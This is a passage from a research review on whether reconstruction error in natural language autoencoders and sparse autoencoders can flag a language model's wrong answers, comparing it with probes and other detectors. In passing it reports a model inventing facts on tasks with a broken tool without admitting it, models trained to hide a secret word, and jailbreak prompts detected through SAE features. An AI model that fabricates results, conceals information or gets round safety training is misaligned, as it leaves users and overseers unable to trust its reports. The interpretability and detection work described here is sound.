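Flow-NLA confabulates less and is about as useful for classification, though its explanations were slightly worse for predicting how Qwen and Apertus would respond to a prompt. Most of its claims still lack support, as expected, because the new reward also measures only how well the text predicts the activation. The argument about averages explains why true information can go unrewarded, but not why fewer false claims appear when the reward changes. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training runs may have contributed.

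Flow-NLA's error would also be a different measure for comparing right and wrong answers, because it depends on the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. Lek and colleagues did not make that comparison.

### Explaining why an answer is wrong

Even a reliable signal that an answer is wrong would not show why the model gave it. Bazzani and Mossing built a test in which every answer is wrong and only the cause differs. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and an incorrect one in the last.

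Bazzani and Mossing then removed the misleading square and asked again. The hint had caused the mistake if Qwen now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge from the explanation at the last square whether the hint had influenced the answer.

The judge's performance improved over the first 100 rounds of NLA training and then levelled off, although the reconstructions kept getting better. Giving the verbalizer activations from more layers and positions didn't help much. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. In that case, even a perfect reconstruction would not reveal the cause of the mistake.

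Other results suggest that explanations can lose useful information during training. Later in training, the explanations became less useful for dating old books, just as they mentioned techniques on the MATH problems less often, even though the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing saw this pattern in an average over 12 training runs, so a single unusual run is unlikely to explain it. By contrast, explanations of models with a secret word continued to improve for most of training. Explanations can therefore get better, get worse or stay the same for a given purpose as reconstruction error falls.

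The wording of the explanations sometimes revealed that an output was false. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 62 office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept those in which it reliably invented the missing fact without admitting it. Some explanations of the invented text contained phrases such as "mock license records". On honest transcripts, the judge raised a false alarm only about 1% of the time. Results varied too much between training runs to compare NLAs on this test. Bazzani and Mossing scored only the wording, so the test doesn't show whether the reconstruction error was also higher for the invented text.

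Finally, they tried rewarding accuracy directly in the last 50 rounds of training, with Claude Opus 4.8 rewarding claims it could verify and penalizing those it could show to be false. An earlier attempt to do this throughout training had made the explanations vague, but limiting it to the end made their checkable claims substantially more accurate with little loss of detail. This did not clearly help identify which wrong answers the hint had caused.

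## Autoencoders trained on true answers, and sparse autoencoders

An NLA can reconstruct an activation badly because the activation is unusual or because the text fails, as when the verbalizer produces a block of emoji. An autoencoder that compresses activations into numbers instead of words could help separate these causes, because it has no verbalizer. If it also had higher errors on Qwen's wrong answers, the activations themselves would have to be unusual. Otherwise, the text would be the likely cause. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, but there is related work on autoencoders trained only on true answers and on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

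### Training only on true answers

A factory that wants to detect faulty parts usually has many pictures of good parts and few of each possible fault. One-class classification deals with this by training on normal examples alone. An encoder g compresses each example x into fewer numbers, a decoder h expands them again, and the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score:

score(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², where x̂ = h(g(x))

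and n is the number of dimensions. The method assumes that the autoencoder will reconstruct anomalies less accurately than normal data. To detect wrong answers, one trains it on activations from true answers.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and both numbers were equal in every true answer, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). An autoencoder that can pass on only one number could learn to keep the average of the two and output it twice, which would reconstruct every true answer exactly. But it would reconstruct the activation (3, 1), whose average is 2, as (2, 2), giving a score of (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. This activation stands out even though the training data contained no false answers, because it breaks a pattern that all the true ones share.

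A one-class autoencoder learns what is normal from correct answers, whereas an NLA learns it from general text, which contains both true and false statements.

Still, a one-class autoencoder learns whatever its training examples have in common, including features unrelated to truth. If they were all short answers about geography, a long, correct answer about chemistry might get a high reconstruction error. A useful control would be to train a second autoencoder on wrong answers to similar questions. If the error measured only resemblance to the training data, right answers should have the higher error in this second autoencoder. If wrong answers were still harder to reconstruct, they would probably be more varied than right ones, which could also explain why an NLA trained on neither group does worse on them.

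### Wagner's thesis

In *Unmasking Hidden Defects in AI with Anomaly Detection in LLM Representation Space*, a master's thesis at TU Munich, Wagner (2025) applied the one-class design to language models by training autoencoders only on residual-stream activations from truthful responses. False answers produced high reconstruction errors at particular tokens, especially in the middle and later layers. An autoencoder that scored one token at a time worked better than those that scored whole sequences.

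Averaging reconstruction error over an answer can hide a high error on a few tokens. Suppose ordinary tokens have an error of 1, and a wrong name in a 20-token answer has an error of 3. The average rises only from 1 to (19 + 3)/20 = 1.1, and normal variation between answers could easily be larger than that increase. Kinoshita's measurements on GSM8K fit Wagner's findings in that they come from single tokens and from layer 20 of 28. But the mistake in a maths solution may occur several lines before the border token, and a token-by-token score would probably be most useful there.

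Wagner detected severe factual errors more reliably than minor or incomplete deviations. That is discouraging for arithmetic, where a wrong solution may differ from a right one by a single number. Similarly, changing the price in the soup problem hardly affected the Qwen NLA's reconstructions.

The university's summary of the thesis gives no detection rates, so it is hard to tell how large these differences were. It reports that the method transferred well across tasks and models, but also lists transfer between models as an open problem, along with the choice of layer and threshold. Those choices matter because the method's main appeal is that it needs no examples of wrong answers, and picking the best layer by testing on labelled mistakes would require them.

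*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) describes an earlier method that also needs only true statements as its reference, but uses subset scanning instead of reconstruction error. Subset scanning looks for groups of activation values that are unusual together. On one hallucination dataset, the method did about as well as a fully supervised baseline and sometimes better. However, it can detect only anomalies, so an ordinary-looking activation is not evidence that a statement is true.

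*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) describes a detector trained on pairs of factual and hallucinated activations. A small network compresses each activation, and a second model estimates how probable the result is. Training teaches the system to give factual activations high probability. Because the training data include hallucinations, the detector's success doesn't show that a model trained only on right answers would identify wrong ones as unusual.

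Reconstruction error has also been used to predict hallucinations outside language models. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) studies networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. The error from encoding and decoding a frame strongly predicted hallucinations, as did disagreement between repeated predictions. The study divides these measures by the amount of motion in the scene, so that a scene doesn't count as a hallucination just because a lot is moving. A comparable correction on GSM8K would divide each error by the typical error for problems of similar length and difficulty.

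### Anomalies with no reconstruction error

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that the assumption behind the one-class score can fail completely. In the two-dimensional example, the activation (100, 100) is far from every true answer, but the autoencoder reconstructs it exactly and so gives it a score of 0.

They prove this more generally for principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions along which the training data vary most. Let the columns of V be these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The reconstruction of a centred row vector x is xVVᵀ. Now take any combination of the same directions, a = cVᵀ. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

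aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error stays zero as c grows, so a can be arbitrarily far from the training data and still be reconstructed perfectly. The same proof covers autoencoders with only linear layers. In experiments with small non-linear autoencoders, Bouman and Heskes found good reconstructions far outside the training data and in the empty space between clusters.

Rescaling activations to length 1, as the NLA score does, would solve the problem with (100, 100), because it would become the same point as (1, 1). It wouldn't help with unusual mixtures of familiar directions, and a wrong answer may be such a mixture. When Qwen writes 19 instead of 11, its activation probably combines a direction for the end of a solution with one for the number 19. Activations from true answers contain both directions too, so an autoencoder trained on them could reconstruct the wrong answer's activation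 perfectly. This weakness makes the method miss wrong answers, but it doesn't explain an observed gap in reconstruction error between true and wrong answers.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

SAEs usually learn from general text, as NLAs do, which makes them the closest available substitute for an NLA without words. In the version that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use, the encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

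z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

where the second term keeps most feature strengths at zero. A larger λ gives a sparser description and usually a larger error. These errors can matter a great deal to the model. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a case in which they degraded performance to about the level of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

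Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what the error x − x̂ consists of. They took about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, fitted linear models to 150,000 of them and tested the models on the rest. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared size of the error, whereas it would explain little if SAEs failed at random. A linear map also explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself, including its direction.

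Part of this predictable error comes from features that a larger SAE would learn. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for SAEs of increasing width on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The curve levels off with 18.6% of the variance in the activations unexplained, or 12.2% when the linear prediction of the error is added. The remaining error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, and an SAE trained directly on this kind of error reconstructed it poorly and learned features that were less interpretable.

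Larger SAEs also had high errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Some activations are evidently hard for SAEs in general to reconstruct, and activations from wrong answers could be among them. Even then, measuring the error may not add much, because its size is nearly a linear function of the activation. A linear classifier trained on the activations could find most of the same difference between right and wrong answers, though it could miss a difference that lies in the 5% to 30% of the variance in error size that the linear function doesn't explain.

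The same regression would show whether NLA errors are equally predictable. It would need more than Kinoshita's 1,319 activations, because each has 3,584 dimensions and an ordinary linear model would overfit with so few.

Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. On GSM8K, the border token comes later in a long solution than in a short one. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, their SAE errors could be higher just because the border token comes later, so a fair comparison would match right and wrong answers by that token's position.

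A low SAE error doesn't guarantee that the features are correct either. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used a toy model with known features and compared trained SAEs with one built from those features. When the SAEs could use fewer features than the data contained, the trained SAEs had lower error because they mixed several features together. Similarly, Zhang and Turner's NLA reconstructed activations well from text that was almost entirely false.

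### The effect of the error on the output

Another way to judge a reconstruction is to substitute it for the original activation in the model and see how the output changes. Engels and colleagues describe an early experiment in which SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. This seemed to show that SAEs lose precisely the information the model needs.

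Later work by Heimersheim and Mendel, and by Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random direction in the comparison with the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations. The SAE errors then did no more damage than shifts in this new direction.

The choice of direction matters because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the directions that affect later layers, while the difference between two real activations lies along directions the model uses. An SAE error therefore seems about as harmful as a small step towards another real activation.

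*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this view. It moves an activation gradually towards a target and records where the output changes most sharply. The results were almost identical whether the target was a real activation or its SAE reconstruction, although the model responded slightly less to the reconstruction.

It is therefore hard to tell from reconstruction error alone what the model has lost. Of two NLA reconstructions with an error of 0.8, one might be missing the layout of the solution and the other the answer. Putting each reconstruction back into Qwen and checking whether the model still gives the same answer would distinguish these cases.

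### SAE error on unfamiliar text

No published study appears to report SAE reconstruction error separately for right and wrong answers. Suresh and colleagues come closest, with a score that is meant to show how unfamiliar an input is:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here, s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which feature i is active. The first term is high when the SAE reconstructs the activation badly, and the second is high when rarely active features respond strongly.

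They trained a small GPT-2 model on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with typos. The table shows the AUROC for telling clean stories from those with typos. Mahalanobis distance, one of the alternatives, is the distance from the average activation, adjusted for how much the activations normally vary in each direction.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
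|---|---|---|
| SAE error and feature surprise | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Output entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words in MMLU questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active SAE features rose as they added typos. Since the underlying questions stayed the same, this is good evidence that unfamiliar input can cause both mistakes and unusual activations, which is one possible explanation for the gap on GSM8K. But the experiment compared clean questions with damaged ones, so it doesn't show whether, among equally damaged questions, the ones Llama got wrong had more unusual activations.

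Of 9,938 prompts designed to make Llama ignore its safety training, 4,571 succeeded, and these activated more features at the last token than the failed prompts did. An anomaly detector that used only the number of additional features classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly. This result is modest, concerns refusals, and is based on the number of features rather than the reconstruction error.

The closest work in mathematics is *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a classifier for reasoning steps. The classifier's many inputs include the influence of "error" nodes on the output.

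Kinoshita's published activations would allow a direct test, given an SAE for layer 20 of Qwen. Each activation would get a single score, which would avoid the problems with scoring separate sentences. If the activations behind the broken explanations also had extreme SAE errors, something would be wrong with the activations, perhaps because the software took them from the wrong token. If their SAE errors were normal, the verbalizer would more likely be at fault.

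### Detectors that use the features

Most hallucination detectors built on SAEs use the features and discard the error. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, take activations from Gemma 2 9B and convert each into 131,072 feature strengths, of which about 30 are active. They then measure the squared distance from the average for factual answers:

E = ‖z − μ_truth‖²

This distance can be large even when the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly. In the two-dimensional example, (100, 100) has no reconstruction error but is far from the average of the true answers. The distance could therefore help detect some anomalies that the error misses, although Bouman and Heskes warn that distances among compressed representations are not always reliable either.

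Chen and colleagues found little difference between factual and hallucinated answers in the early layers and a large difference in the late layers, which broadly agrees with Wagner's result. Some of the increase may occur simply because activations tend to get longer in later layers, which makes the squared distances between them larger.

The distance only serves to choose the layers. Within them, Chen and colleagues look for features that raise the score of the wrong answer relative to the correct one:

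Cᵢ = zᵢ dᵢ · (u_wrong − u_correct)

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and u_wrong and u_correct are the directions that the model uses to score the two answers as its next token. They keep the 100 features with the largest values and train a classifier on labelled examples. The method outperformed the alternatives they tested on two question-answering datasets, but it needs known wrong answers during training and doesn't show that wrong answers are harder to reconstruct.

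Other features may indicate whether the model has the knowledge to answer. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) mentions earlier work that found directions corresponding to known and unknown entities. A detector could check whether the unknown-entity direction is active when someone asks about an obscure person. The features represent this signal, so an SAE that captured it well would have lower reconstruction error.

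Detectors that rely on features can also fail on new data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that performance could fall to the level of guessing when detectors' settings were tuned on one dataset and tested on another. It also found that simple linear classifiers on activations often matched or beat SAE-based ones. A detector based on reconstruction error wouldn't necessarily do better, because a change of dataset can also make correct answers unfamiliar.

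## Using reconstruction error to detect wrong answers

Training a detector based on reconstruction error would not require collecting wrong answers, because the NLA learns from general text. Labelled answers would be needed only to set a threshold and check the results. But nobody appears to have published an AUROC for such a detector. *NLA Thought Anchors* reports a difference in averages, and Denamganaï's 60% is for telling true explanations from false ones.

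### Building the detector

Each NLA works at a single layer, so the choice of NLA determines the layer. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses layer 20, which is a reasonable place to look. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained linear classifiers on every layer of the base version of this model to distinguish true from false responses. On one dataset, the classifiers on layers 17 to 21 performed best.

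The border token is convenient on GSM8K, but most tasks have no such marker. The first token after the answer would work on more tasks. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) used the newline after the answer, where the activation can reflect the whole question and answer but nothing later. Gemma 3 27B's activation at that token predicted whether the model would call its own answer correct when asked, with an AUROC of 0.986. This is different from predicting whether the answer is correct, because Gemma called 68% of its wrong answers correct.

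The verbalizer then writes K explanations of the activation h, and the reconstructor turns each complete explanation into a vector ĥₖ. The score is the average error:

s = (1/K) Σₖ 2(1 − cos(h, ĥₖ))

The detector flags an answer if s exceeds a threshold τ. One way to set τ is to score a few hundred correct answers and choose the value that 20% of them exceed, which fixes the false-alarm rate at about 20%. Wrong answers are needed only to measure how many the detector catches. The same threshold is then tested on new problems, and finally on a different task.

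The threshold can fail on a new task even if the error still ranks answers well. Hu and Greenblatt found that much of the Qwen NLA's error on competition problems was a displacement shared by all the problems. Suppose a new task raises every score by one standard deviation. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but if the scores are normally distributed, 56% of right answers would be flagged as wrong instead of 20%. A test on new data should therefore report the false-alarm rate at the old threshold as well as the AUROC.

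### From a gap in means to a detection rate

The AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer scores above a random right one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ, and the means differ by Δ. The difference between one wrong score and one right score is then also normal, with mean Δ and standard deviation σ√2. The chance that it is positive is

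AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)) = Φ(d/√2), where d = Δ/σ

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The results of Lee and colleagues are consistent with this formula. Along the direction that best summarizes the difference between true and false responses in their data, d ranged from 1.2 to 1.6. The formula then gives AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.87, and the measured AUROCs cover the same range. The scores weren't exactly normal, so the formula seems to tolerate moderate departures from normality.

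On GSM8K, the cosine gap between correct and wrong answers at the border token is 0.188, but nobody has published the standard deviation. The AUROC would be about 0.75 if the standard deviation is 0.2 and about 0.91 if it is 0.1. Using squared error instead of cosine gives the same AUROC, because it doubles both the gap and the standard deviation.

Even a detector with a good AUROC can produce mostly false alarms when wrong answers are rare. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that catches 70% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 20% of the right ones will flag 70 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so 28% of its flags are correct. Checking the flagged answers still finds errors at nearly three times the rate of checking answers at random, and only 4% of the unflagged answers are wrong. At the same detection and false alarm rates, 60% of the flags would be correct if 30% of all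 answers were wrong, but only about 3% would be if 1% were wrong.

The table applies the same calculation to the GSM8K gap, again with 10% of answers wrong and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

| Standard deviation of the cosine | d | AUROC | Wrong answers caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.88 | 0.91 | 85% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 54% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 41% | 19% |

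The relevant standard deviation is between answers, after averaging over explanations. The sample rows on the *NLA Thought Anchors* card suggest that the choice of explanation adds little to it. For the fabric problem, the cosines of single sentences have a standard deviation of 0.10, but the averages for the seven explanations have a standard deviation of only 0.025. If other problems are similar, most of the spread would come from differences between problems, so one or two explanations would work almost as well as 40. However, the fabric problem is only one example, with a right answer, and explanations of wrong answers vary more in length and sometimes break down completely.

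The usefulness of reconstruction error also depends on how the scores of wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the gap comes entirely from 31% of wrong answers with a cosine near zero. The AUROC would be only about 0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.66, but a strict threshold would catch 31 of every 100 wrong answers with hardly any false alarms. For someone with time to check only a few answers, that may be more useful than an AUROC of 0.75. If those 31 were malformed solutions, however, a text search for the missing marker would find them without measuring reconstruction error.

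### What the error can add to a probe

Apart from sampling noise, the reconstruction error depends only on the activation, so it contains no information about correctness that the activation lacks. With enough labelled examples, a probe (a classifier trained directly on the activations) could in principle learn to use the same information. Adding the error can improve the probe's predictions only if labels are scarce or the probe is too simple to learn how the error depends on the activation.

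Probes can also use differences that the error hardly registers. Lee and colleagues studied three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets. The models read true and false responses that had already been written, and the researchers compared the average activations:

δ = μ_false − μ_true

They found that the difference between the groups is mostly this single shift in the mean. A score based on δ alone averaged an AUROC of 0.834, and a regularized linear probe on the full activation reached 0.952. When they removed δ from the activations, detection fell to chance.

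This direction accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the activations. The Qwen NLA leaves about 25% of the variance unexplained on its own training data, so it could preserve such a direction or lose it entirely with little change in the total error. A difference in mean activation between right and wrong answers also need not make either group harder to reconstruct. If right answers lie on one side of the overall average and wrong answers lie equally far away on the other, a probe can separate them even if their reconstruction errors are the same.

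The mean-shift result applies only narrowly. The directions for different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.12. In a pilot with 817 TruthfulQA answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself, the direction learned from prewritten responses had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. A probe for GSM8K would therefore have to be trained on the model's own solutions.

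The most direct comparison between an NLA and a probe concerns whether pressure changed a model's answer, not whether the answer was correct. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked models survey questions with and without pressure towards one option. A classifier that used the words of the NLA's explanation identified the model's chosen answer almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.98, but reached only 0.58 to 0.60 when predicting whether the pressure had changed that answer. A linear probe on the same activations scored 0.06 to 0.28 higher on that prediction.

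Sood also added a sentence to each explanation stating whether the pressure had worked. The true sentence improved the reconstruction no more than its negation did, so training would not have rewarded the verbalizer for including it. The experiment didn't test whether the error was higher when the pressure had worked. It does show that an activation can contain information about how the model reached its answer that neither the explanation nor the reconstructor uses.

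### Probes on questions and answers

Some probes predict whether a model will answer correctly before it has written anything. *No Answer Needed* describes linear probes on the activation at the end of the question, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted correctness on other kinds of factual question, but they worked less well on problems requiring mathematical reasoning. A probe on the question alone can't detect mistakes in the working, so it can estimate only whether the model usually solves that kind of problem.

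Wrong answers are easier to detect with access to the answer as well as the question. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on activations from intermediate layers, with GPT-4o judging which answers were correct. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the GSM8K experiment, on four question-answering datasets. The AUROCs were between 0.82 and 0.87 with activations from the question alone, and between 0.87 and 0.94 when the answer was included. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.74 to 0.81 on the same datasets.

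These results set a high standard, although none of these datasets consists of worked maths problems. If the gap on comparable questions were the same as on GSM8K, reconstruction error would need a standard deviation of about 0.1 just to reach the middle of that range.

A very simple probe may be enough when labels are scarce. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes the average difference between right and wrong answers from 50 labelled examples and scores a new answer with a single dot product. Its AUROC was 0.693, well above a baseline using the model's output probabilities. A detector based on reconstruction error also needs some labelled answers to set its threshold, so it would have to outperform this probe to be worth using as a way to save labels.

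### Signals on maths problems

Detectors seem to do worse on GSM8K than on factual questions. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports that semantic entropy, tested on Mistral 7B, had an AUROC of 0.525 on GSM8K and 0.703 on TriviaQA. A method called CES had the second-best AUROC on GSM8K, 0.685. These detectors use only the model's outputs, not its activations.

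Zhao and colleagues tried to detect wrong steps in a solution from the computation that produced them. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, first replaces part of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the output of the part it replaces rather than its own input, using a small number of features.

For each reasoning step, the software works backwards from the model's output and builds a graph of which tokens and features influenced it, and how strongly. It keeps the nodes and links that account for most of the influence, such as 80%, and summarizes the result as a list of numbers, including the number of active features, their distribution across the layers, how densely they are connected and the entropy of the output. A classifier made of many small decision trees learns from labelled steps which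 combinations of these numbers indicate a mistake.

A larger model labeled the GSM8K steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial subset by hand. The table compares their method with the energy score, computed from the model's raw next-token scores, and two simpler baselines.

| Method | AUROC, GSM8K steps | False alarms when catching 95% of wrong GSM8K steps | AUROC, synthetic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
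| Circuit-based verification | 0.702 | 80% | 0.925 |
| Energy | 0.626 | 86% | 0.765 |
| Linear probe on the average activation | 0.559 | 90% | 0.542 |
| Highest output probability | 0.549 | 92% | 0.619 |

The linear probe performs much worse here than the probes in the previous studies. It uses the average activation over a whole step, and a single wrong number may hardly change that average. So reconstruction error has a weaker baseline to beat on GSM8K than on trivia, and an AUROC of 0.75 would be respectable. But these scores are for individual steps, whereas Kinoshita compared final answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

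The method also transferred poorly. When trained only on synthetic arithmetic, it had an AUROC of 0.570 on GSM8K steps, lower than the energy score's, which needs no training. Training on synthetic arithmetic, GSM8K, and logical expressions together brought the AUROC back to 0.706. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks produce different error patterns.

In a plot of the graph summaries reduced to two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider distribution of right ones. Many mistakes apparently come from computations that look much like successful ones. This is discouraging for reconstruction error in particular, because a detector that treats wrong answers as anomalies would miss these mistakes. However, two dimensions of a graph summary may hide differences that are present in the activations.

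### Performance on new data

Many detectors score well because of how researchers built the test. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a false answer. On HaluEval, one of the four, comparing the words of the two answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 without any access to the model. The paper's own probe, which shares the name DRIFT with a different method, scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but its score fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

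HaloScope, one of the 22 detectors, closely resembles the NLA approach. In this comparison, it compresses activations to their main directions of variation and uses the reconstruction error as its score. On Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51 on five datasets and 0.67 on the sixth, HaluBench, where the best supervised probes reached 0.91. Bhatnagar and colleagues instead describe HaloScope as a small classifier trained on the compressed activations, and report AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 on Qwen's answers. The models and datasets differ, but the contrast suggests that the better results come from the trained classifier rather than the reconstruction error. An NLA's error could still behave differently, because an NLA reconstructs activations from text.

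Results on transfer between datasets also conflict. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a detector at layer 19 of Qwen on one dataset and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 for questions alone and between 0.75 and 0.93 with answers included. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their probe on HaluBench, it reached 0.80 there but only 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five datasets. The results probably differ because the first study's datasets are similar, with three of the four consisting of short factual questions. The second study mixes legal, medical and general questions with summaries of supplied documents. Transfer from GSM8K to other arithmetic problems would therefore be weak evidence of transfer to essays or code.

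A detector may learn to recognize the type of task instead of the mistakes. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* examines RAGTruth, a dataset that combines three tasks. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses to one task, describing structured data, and in about half of its responses to the other two. Flagging every response to the structured-data task gives an AUROC of 0.71, almost as high as the leading detector's 0.73 to 0.75. A linear probe on the activations reached 0.80 on RAGTruth, but 0.51 when tested on another dataset, SQuAD.

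Reconstruction error would be vulnerable to the same effect. The Qwen NLA reconstructs maths prompts badly, and a small model may also get more maths problems wrong than trivia questions. In a mixed test set, the error could then appear to detect wrong answers when it was only detecting maths. An evaluation therefore has to compare right and wrong answers within each task before combining the results.

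### Cost

In a reply to a reader, Kinoshita says the GSM8K run took about 24 hours on two RTX 3090 graphics cards, or about 65 seconds per problem, with 40 explanations for each. Kinoshita doesn't say in the reply whether the time covers one token position or both. Kinoshita expects a data-centre card such as an A100 to be much faster.

Writing the explanations probably takes most of the time. Because the verbalizer is about as large as Qwen, one explanation takes roughly as much computation as one more attempt at a short maths problem. Instead of generating 40 explanations, one could have Qwen attempt the problem 40 more times and take the most common answer. That would measure how consistent the model is and might also correct the mistake. A probe needs even less computation, and the one in *DRIFT* uses less than 0.1% of the computation for generating a single token.

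The obvious saving is to sample fewer explanations, which the small variation on the fabric problem suggests would cost little accuracy. A further saving would help with long texts, where even one explanation per token is too expensive. Bazzani and Mossing average the activations at w neighbouring positions and have the NLA describe the average:

h̄(t) = (1/w) Σᵢ h(t − i) / ‖h(t − i)‖, for i from 0 to w − 1

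An NLA variant was trained on a mixture of single activations and averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 positions. With averages over w = 16 positions, a 200-token solution needs 13 explanations instead of 200.

Averaging can hurt or help, depending on how much of the text carries the relevant information. Models trained to hide a secret word represented it most clearly at the start of their reply, and wider averages made it harder to recover. When a model invented a fact, information about the invention was present throughout the passage, so it appeared in explanations more often as the average widened, until the window became longer than the passage. A slip in arithmetic may begin at a single number, so a wide average could hide it. The tests on secret words and invented facts used the text of the explanations, and nobody has tested whether reconstruction error on averaged activations differs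 between right and wrong answers.

One could also train a small model to predict the NLA's average error from the activation. Training it would require no correctness labels, so any text would work, and the verbalizer would not have to run for every answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu test a similar shortcut for semantic entropy. But if a linear model predicted the error well, as it does for SAEs, an ordinary linear probe could learn the same score.

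### A test of added value

A useful test would measure how much reconstruction error improves a prediction that already uses signals that take less compute. Kumaran and colleagues' analysis offers a template. They tested whether adding a model's stated confidence to its token probabilities better predicted whether it would endorse its own answer. Token probabilities alone gave an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised it to 0.832. For predicting whether the answer was correct, the two signals were about equally good on their own, at 0.76 and 0.74.

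For an NLA, one would fit

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × token probability + β₂ × probe score + β₃ × difficulty + β₄ × reconstruction error

where P is the probability that the answer is wrong, and then fit the same model without the last term. The improvement in AUROC on held-out tasks is what the error adds. A β₄ that differs significantly from zero isn't enough, because in a large sample even a tiny improvement can be significant.

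The probe score for each answer must come from a probe that did not train on that answer. Otherwise the probe could memorize the labels, and the reconstruction error would add nothing to its predictions. Kinoshita has published the layer-20 activations for GSM8K, so anyone could train this probe now. It would be worth comparing a probe trained on 50 labels with one trained on several hundred, because the error's main advantage should appear when labels are few.

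Studies of reconstruction error and correctness need more than one control for problem difficulty. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, but prompt length, a crude measure, reached 0.657 on its own. On GSM8K, solution length and the number of steps in the reference solution would be similar baselines. A stricter control is to compare only right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

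The test set must also contain enough right and wrong answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four detectors on two small models that answered only 5 and 12 of 200 trivia questions correctly. With so few right answers, the 95% intervals for the AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, and the order of the detectors changed from one model to the other. On GSM8K, a model with a 90% success rate would give 132 wrong and 1,187 right answers, and an AUROC of 0.75 would have an interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.80. That is precise enough to show whether reconstruction error can detect wrong answers at all, but detecting a small improvement over a probe would probably require more problems or several attempts at each.

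The last baseline is a language model that reads the solution and judges whether it is right. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study that tested how well NLAs and other tools for reading activations could predict whether changes to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. The tools did no better than a model with only the transcript. The mistake in a GSM8K solution is usually visible in the working, so a model that checks the arithmetic may find it without access to the activations.
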